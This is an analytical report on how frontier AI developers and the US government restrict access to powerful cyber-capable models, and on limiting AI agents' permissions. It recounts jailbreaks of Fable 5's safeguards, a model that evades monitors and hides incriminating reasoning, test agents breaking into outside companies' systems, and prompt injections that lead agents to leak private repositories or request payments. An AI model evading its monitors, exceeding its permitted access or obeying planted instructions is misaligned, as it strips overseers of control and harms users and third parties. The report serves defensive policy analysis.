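Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 answers in one day and each account may request 100. The attacker needs 100 accounts. If opening an account takes only an email address, at a cost of perhaps 10 cents, evading the limit costs 10 dollars. If it takes a passport and a live selfie, and a usable stolen identity costs 200 dollars, the same evasion costs 20,000 dollars and gives the developer 100 chances to notice a fake. (All the prices are invented.) In general,

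cost of evasion = (answers needed ÷ limit per account) × cost of one identity.

Halving the limit would double the attacker's cost but also inconvenience every honest customer. The stronger identity check multiplies the cost by 2,000. A rate limit matters only for work that takes many attempts, such as searching a large program for flaws, so it won't stop someone who needs a single answer.

OpenAI bans members from reselling Daybreak access or passing it on to customers, because unvetted people could then avoid the identity check by working through one vetted account. However, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, approved security companies in a separate partner programme can build the restricted models into products for their own clients. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only if customers can neither direct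 the model nor see its raw output.

### Who chooses the trusted users

The developers decide who is admitted to these programmes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, in which two AI companies help to decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic rejects may have to compete with one it admitted. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase can guarantee access, which makes access harder to buy but also gives a rejected firm few grounds for appeal.

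Governments have a small role in deciding who gets access. Anthropic reviews applications for its Specialized tier together with the US government. This may improve the vetting, since officials know more than a software company about who runs a power grid, but it may worry foreign grid operators, who would need to apply through the US government.

### Which came first, the gate or the ability?

Each company sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines High in cybersecurity as the ability either to build working attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws, or to help substantially with complex, stealthy break-ins. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reserves Critical for a model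 that can do such work across many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a package of safeguards, mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and against theft of the model.

| Model or ability | Gate announced | Gate in use | Developer's judgement of the ability | Order |
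|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (Anthropic) | September 2023, as a planned standard | May 2025 | Not yet settled in May 2025 | Gate first, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology (OpenAI) | June 2025 | July 2025 | High, July 2025 | Together, after a month's warning |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (OpenAI) | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026, as a pilot | High, 5 February 2026 | Together, after eight weeks' warning |
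| Claude Mythos Preview, cyber (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | April 2026 | By April 2026 | Together; general release withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (OpenAI) | 10 August 2026, for the Blue and Red tiers | August 2026 | Possibly Critical on 7 August; Critical by 1 September | Release waited |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 10 August 2026, for the Red tier | 5 November 2026, with extra approval | Critical, by 5 November 2026 | Red tier first, by three months |
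| Anthropic's next frontier models | 30 November 2026, for the pause | Misuse filters not yet good enough | No rating yet | General release waiting |

Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards come closest to a gate built ahead of time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared them although its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It then switched them on for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether that model needed them. Its policy required stronger protection unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. Uncertainty therefore led to more protection, much as it would under the buffer Karnofsky recommends for if-then commitments.

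OpenAI has used similar reasoning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company warned about biological weapons in June 2025 and released ChatGPT Agent, its first model rated High in biology, the following month. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of hacking contest, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. In December, OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It also said it would introduce a trusted access programme, but it had not yet decided which abilities to restrict.

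The pilot opened eight weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but chose to treat it as High. The warning gave OpenAI enough time to set up a process for checking identities, but would have come far too late for a control that needed new hardware.

### Mythos and the value of a head start

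Anthropic's staging of access to Claude Mythos Preview was cruder at first. In April 2026 the company gave the unreleased model to selected firms so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). This effort, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 participants, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic roughly quadrupled that number in June. Later that month it announced Fable 5, a version of the same class of model. A separate programme let vetted teams use Anthropic's less capable models with fewer safeguards, but the company did not combine the two programmes into the present three tiers until October.

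A handpicked list works well as a gate for 50 well-known companies, but not for the thousands of hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers who also have systems to defend. For six months, Anthropic therefore gave its most capable defensive tool mainly to organisations it already knew or had time to examine one by one.

The delay was meant to let defenders fix software before attackers had similar tools, and some evidence suggests it helped. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic's figures come from a survey of some partners, and it considers them an undercount. But they don't show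 how many of the flaws have been repaired, and attackers can still exploit any that haven't.

### Astra and the gate inside the company

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release during those weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

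OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that some Daybreak organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later. It has only partly done so, since the current rules give Blue members fewer refusals from Astra only if they belong to an organisation with Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval outright, so access to the more permissive behaviour has tightened as the models have improved.

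The safeguards were still imperfect after the delay. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters around the model and later monitoring could still stop some of the requests it did not refuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) finds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to.

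Even perfect restrictions on customers would not have covered use inside the company, where staff and software use a model for months between training and release. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development for models that reach Critical. These safeguards were not fully ready in time. When OpenAI announced its suspicions in August, some of its internal work with Astra did not yet meet the new security requirements, and it paused that work.

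By then, some of OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. OpenAI's customer programme had been running for almost seven months before Astra's release, but the company added some of the controls on its own use of its models only after this accident.

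GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for security work, arrived in November with another Critical rating. The Red tier was ready by then, but Red membership makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, not for GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would initially get the model.

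These dates are limited as evidence because the developer decides when to test a model, what score counts as dangerous and when to announce the result. A company that recognises an ability late will therefore appear to have built its gate early. OpenAI's rating of Astra took considerable judgement. The model scored 100% on a public test of its ability to write attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. The company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and brought in experts for further assessments before it settled on a rating of Critical.

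### How the promises changed

The companies set the thresholds in their own documents, which they have since rewritten. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards scored medium or lower. The April 2025 version dropped that score and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, with OpenAI deciding whether they do. Astra met this requirement despite its Critical rating. It might have met the older one too, but OpenAI would have had to defend a specific score.

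The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic kept its central promise in May 2025, when it switched on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Yet *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company softened other commitments around that release. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before going further with models that needed ASL-3, but it dropped this from later versions. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Outsiders could see the change because the company publishes its revisions,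 but customers and critics had little time to object.

A larger change followed in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whether Anthropic delays now depends largely on whether it has a significant lead, on the reasoning that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful ones continue. That may be correct, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip safeguards.

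*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless paused general release of new advanced models nine months later, on 30 November, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

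Amodei says no incident forced the decision, so the company can reverse it just as freely, and outsiders cannot easily tell when its filters will be good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. That weakens the argument that investors will always punish caution, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

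Amodei also calls for the law to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

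### What state laws require

Two state laws cover these frameworks, but neither requires a particular gate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what safeguards they apply. They must also follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation.

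A developer could comply with SB 53 without checking users' identities, unless its own framework commits it to doing so. If the framework does, the state can fine the developer for not running the checks, which gives the commitment more force than it had as a voluntary policy. But SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can lawfully remove a gate it finds inconvenient by changing the framework first.

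## How have limits on model access been bypassed or overridden?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected companies. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The story, published on 21 April, relied on documents and an unnamed person who knew about the access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member's work as a contractor for Anthropic helped the group get in, and that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

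An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The claim that nobody used the model for an attack therefore depends on Bloomberg's source and documents.

As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but had no copy of its parameters, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, but had to notice it first. The group had access for two weeks, which is a long time for strangers to have a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

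### Everyone who holds a key

Any one partner with access to a model can let an outsider in, whereas a bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys. Suppose, for illustration, that each key-holder or partner has a 5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. If two must both fail, the chance is 0.25%. If any one of 50 is enough, it is about 92%, and with 200 it is close to certain. Cutting each partner's chance to 0.1% would lower the chance for 200 partners to 18%, so the security of each partner matters at least as much as the number of partners.

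David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have gained access, which is a guess, although a state intelligence service has far more resources than a chat group.

But the access reportedly came through a contractor and a vendor, not through one of the companies that Anthropic had chosen to receive the model. The developer's own suppliers also have access, and vetting customers does not screen them.

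Anthropic has since tightened the programme's rules on user numbers, devices and logins. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that with Fable 5, the version of the model built for the public, the company began keeping customer data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. Whether or not the April incident prompted these changes, they should make a repeat harder to carry out and easier to notice.

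Security failures involving suppliers have continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems after a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards, as the tests required. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), researchers at the start-up Cathedral said in October that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact details but no model parameters, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

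### Learning from the answers

Distillation lets a developer get around an access gate without breaking it. The developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Each question can be harmless, such as a programming exercise, so a filter that checks requests one at a time would not block it. The filter keeps forbidden answers out of the copy's training data, but the copy still learns general programming skill, and a model that programs well has probably learned much of what it needs to find flaws in other people's programs.

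On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), but that defence does not address the complaint about breaking the terms of service.

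One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stricter identity checks could keep open-weight models further behind if the official is right, but otherwise they would burden customers and gain little time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

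The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they usually trail the leading American models by months. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, the model it most resembled. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. That was less than two months after Anthropic released Fable 5 and three to four months after it announced Mythos Preview. One benchmark is thin evidence, since a model that does well on it can trail badly on others.

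On easier tasks, freely available models may not lag behind restricted ones at all. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In a test, Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending Fable 5 at the time, but in general a gate around a model controls access only to capabilities that freely available models lack.

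A lag of a few months also makes less difference to ability than it once did. If open-weight models follow the trend METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little under half as long as those the leader can complete.

### What a few months are worth

If nobody uses the delay, a gate only postpones the harm. Four months without attacks still have some value, but the world is no safer when the gate stops working. Software is a good case for delay because defenders can use the time to make permanent repairs.

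The value depends on how fast repairs reach the machines that need them. Suppose defenders have a fix for a flaw on the day they get the restricted model, and the share of machines still exposed then halves every *h* months. After a lag of *L* months, that share is 2^(−*L*/*h*). The halving times in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of system | Exposed share halves every | Still exposed after 2 months | After 4 months | After 12 months |
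|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 2 weeks | 6% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| Company servers | 3 months | 63% | 40% | 6% |
| Industrial equipment | 2 years | 94% | 89% | 71% |

A gate that provides a four-month delay therefore helps browser users a great deal but does little for a water company with old control equipment. Firefox, for example, normally updates itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in the browser by 21 April.

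The table is also too generous, because defenders need time to find the flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing partners were still finding them in July. If discoveries are spread evenly over a four-month lead, defenders have an average of only two months to repair each flaw. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so people who update late may be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

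Restricting access for four months would do much less to protect against AI that can help make biological weapons. Vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed with a software update, and laboratories would need far longer than four months to develop and distribute a vaccine. A gate on that ability has to last indefinitely, or at least for the years it takes to build defences.

### Does restricting access make people less safe?

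Some critics think that gates are counterproductive. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who cannot get a model through a supervised service will look for it elsewhere. They may run an open-weight model on their own machines, use a foreign provider or buy smuggled chips, and nobody will see what they do. Countries without large data centres also depend on open-weight models because they cannot train their own. Restricting those models would leave these countries relying on a few foreign companies.

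Gomes supports the claim about displacement with a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. Of these leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that some employees evade bans, but they mostly want to save time, so it doesn't show that people looking for help with an attack become more dangerous when a developer turns them away.

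Displacement increases the danger only if the alternative is nearly as good as the gated model. During the lag it isn't, at least for the hardest tasks. Supervision would also have to stop or catch enough people to outweigh the extra help they would get from the better model. Gomes's argument is stronger once open-weight models catch up, because a developer that keeps turning people away then prevents little and can no longer monitor them.

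The paper's preferred solution is to publish models widely and put the safeguards in the chips. Some of those safeguards, such as flexHEGs, exist only as prototypes, and until they are ready people could run the published models on old chips without them. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that a developer that publishes too early cannot correct the mistake.

Gomes's objection applies mainly to restriction without a supervised alternative. Where a developer offers vetted users a monitored service, Gomes expects more people to stay where someone can audit them. Trusted access programmes offer such a service, but only to users who are admitted. In June 2026, the United States issued an order that cut everyone off and left no such alternative.

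### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for every customer.

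| From | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | None |
| 1 July | The same US organisations, with talks about adding others | The public |

The dispute began with the Amazon researchers' report. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the working parts of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, exposed a few minor flaws and gave users nothing they could not get from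 other public models (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Independent experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the facts. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he is right, the order cut off Fable 5's users, but people could still use other public models for what worried the government.

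Anthropic got the models back partly by adding another filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The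 other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground fits poorly because the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy. Both grounds also depend on treating remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

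Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that giving a foreign developer access to a model might amount to handing over the technology because the developer can distil the model from its answers. But export rules let companies release a finished program to foreign nationals inside the United States without treating it as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. The article concludes that the order's legal basis is novel and uncertain, while Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the authority plausible. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

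### The list of trusted partners

The government asked OpenAI to limit access but did not order it to. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. About 20 customers had approval at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved them one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. OpenAI agreed to it as the quickest way to a general release. The model had not reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own tests, so the government was restricting access at a lower capability level than OpenAI would have considered necessary.

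An executive order of 2 June had set up what the government described as a voluntary framework, under which officials could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order against Anthropic amounted to the compulsory approval that the framework had disclaimed, with even less process.

In July, two sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. According to The Next Web, the White House replied that it does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both statements could technically be true, but Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for more than two weeks, and a company in that position may find it hard to refuse a request.

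The government finished the framework in August and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that outsiders could not tell who counted as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government did. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, though outsiders still did not understand how the programme worked. A hospital that wants early access to a defensive tool cannot prepare an application without knowing the criteria. Keeping the tests secret may be reasonable, since a published test is easier to cheat, but that does not justify hiding the admission rules.

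The framework also leaves a way around limits on access. It gives developers a way to cooperate with officials before a release but does not restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Senate Democrats claim that unclear American rules have encouraged American companies to turn to those models, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026).

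### Did the companies build the government's lever?

The government needed only a letter to shut the models off, but the companies' access tiers mattered when it wanted to let some people back in. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the partial release of 26 June mirrored Anthropic's own strategy of starting with selected organisations. The tiers also help to explain why Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned before Fable 5. Mythos 5 came with a list of vetted users, so officials could approve some of them. Fable 5 had safeguards but a huge public user base, and it stayed off for longer.

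On one reading, this is useful preparation. If a model had a dangerous flaw, a tiered programme would let power companies and hospitals keep their defensive tools while the developer repaired it. Without tiers, officials can only allow access to everyone or to no one. The Just Security article on Mythos argues that governments need the power to pause a release, because in April nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the company from publishing the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also called for such a power days before the order, with protections against political favouritism.

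On the other reading, the companies had built a system that whoever holds power could use to control access. They had already identified and vetted their customers and could cut any of them off, so officials only had to decide which ones to allow. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, without a law or any oversight. There was also reason to worry about the administration's motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models, though this doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment.

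A more precise gate is also easier to abuse, because fewer people notice. The June order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, so it drew attention at once, and the government lifted it after 18 days. If Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality, Americans would have noticed little, and the controls on foreigners might have lasted much longer. Removing one company from a list of a hundred would attract even less attention.

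Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the first reading more convincing, but the companies' own programmes offer little such protection. A government that controls the list can withdraw a customer's access at its own discretion, as Anthropic can.

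## How are an AI agent's permissions limited, and do the limits hold in use?

Limits on model access control who may use a model. When someone runs the model as an agent, other limits control what the agent may do, such as which files it can open, which email accounts it can send from and how much money it can spend. These limits are usually controlled by whoever runs the agent, such as a company's IT department or a programmer working alone. That person can often change a limit in minutes, so these gates are easy both to build and to loosen.

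### From a proposal to an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a runtime, a program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps for an agent asked to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a structured request to call the weather service. The runtime makes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then requests the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

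Many tools also require a credential, commonly a token, which is a string of characters that an online service accepts as proof of permission. Some tokens work for whoever holds them, so the service cannot distinguish the right agent from a thief. The permission labels on OAuth tokens, described in the first section, are called scopes.

A sandbox limits an agent from outside by restricting which files, networks and programs it can reach. It can stop the agent from wiping the disk, but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, it cannot determine whether the user's task called for sending a particular email.

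Agents can also delegate part of a task, along with some authority, to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. Every credential in the chain is valid, including the sub-agent's credential for making payments, so the payment service accepts the request even though nobody with the right to approve the payment has done so.

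The runtime is a natural place for a gate because every tool call passes through it, but it also handles messages from strangers. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four ran their file access controls with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may therefore be able to switch off the controls. Operating systems separated these jobs decades ago, and the researchers think many of the agents' weaknesses have similarly well-known remedies.

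### Five places to narrow a permission

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. Its user has given it an older type of token with the broad "repo" scope, which lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, a task that takes two read-only tools in that repository.

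For example, if the user can access 50 repositories, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, 800 of which can change something. The task needs only two combinations, both read-only.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which someone could remove the excess. The right-hand column applies them to this task.

| Level | What the limit controls | For the summary of issues |
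|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | The two that read issues |
| Call | Whether the present step needs the tool | Reading issues, but not after the summary is finished |
| Argument | The details of the call, such as a file, recipient or amount | This repository only |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | The text of each issue, without reporters' email addresses |
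| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A translator gets the text but no token |

Limits at different levels catch different mistakes. Hiding 38 tools doesn't stop an agent from using the remaining two to read a private repository. Preventing that requires a limit on the tools' arguments. But a limit on arguments doesn't protect an email address in an issue the agent is allowed to read.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction, planted in a public repository, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that allowed only reading that public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a program, which requires write permission, and the one after that might involve another repository. A user who has to create a new token for each task will soon create one with broad permissions instead.

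People gave software too many permissions long before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Agents add a new problem because they choose their own tools. In a test of 11 AI agents across 544 scenarios, six of them picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Removing the stronger tool is therefore much more reliable than trusting the model to choose well.

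### Permissions for one task at a time

Companies usually assign permissions by job, because reviewing each employee's permissions for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as written text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second. Noyan tested this idea in the experiment that measured exposure at an invented company.

The experiment used 600 office tasks from six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan trained a small language model (355 million parameters) on 500 of the tasks to choose the permissions, then tested it on the other 100.

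The 84.4% cut in exposure reported earlier overstates how well the system works, because the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. A system that granted no permissions would score 100%. The full system left 23 of the 100 test tasks without a permission they needed.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be necessary, averaged over the types of permission. No version met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the small model on its own. But it gave 42% of tasks a permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the small model.

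A more capable classifier might not help much, because some permissions were too broad. "Read the database" covers both a list of office addresses and customers' financial records, and this permission accounted for 34% of the danger from unnecessary grants. Splitting it would let the system allow access to one without the other.

Noyan claims that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however well it reasons or evades detection. The small model doesn't have to become more capable as the agent does, because it only has to work out what a job requires. That is much easier than judging whether a clever agent is behaving honestly.

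The claim is correct about the credential itself, as long as the agent can't find a copy elsewhere, such as a password in a file it is allowed to read. It gives less assurance that the right credentials are withheld. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much. The experiment did not measure this risk, because all 600 tasks were legitimate. Companies will also give more capable agents bigger jobs, so a task-based system may have reason to withhold fewer credentials as agents improve. "Summarise this invoice" justifies one or two permissions, but "keep the online shop running" could justify nearly all of them.

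### When harmless permissions combine

An agent's permissions can be dangerous in combination. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads customers' records and another that reads strangers' emails may each be safe, but an agent that does both and can also send email might follow a stranger's instruction to forward the records.

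One remedy is to forbid certain pairs of permissions. Noyan tested rules such as removing an agent's access to the web if it could also read the database. When the rules applied to each department's full set of permissions, as they would if the classifier had failed, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of the 57 would have used both forbidden permissions. A gate that blocked the agent only when it tried to use the second permission would avoid most of these false alarms, but Noyan has not yet tested one.

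Such a gate would also need a record of what the agent had done, because taking away permission to read a file does not remove the file's contents from the conversation. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that each session keep its history. If an agent has read private data and a stranger's message, it cannot receive permission to send anything out, even if it no longer has access to the data, until its owner starts a new session and discards the old context. Their method would not track information that the agent had already passed to someone else.

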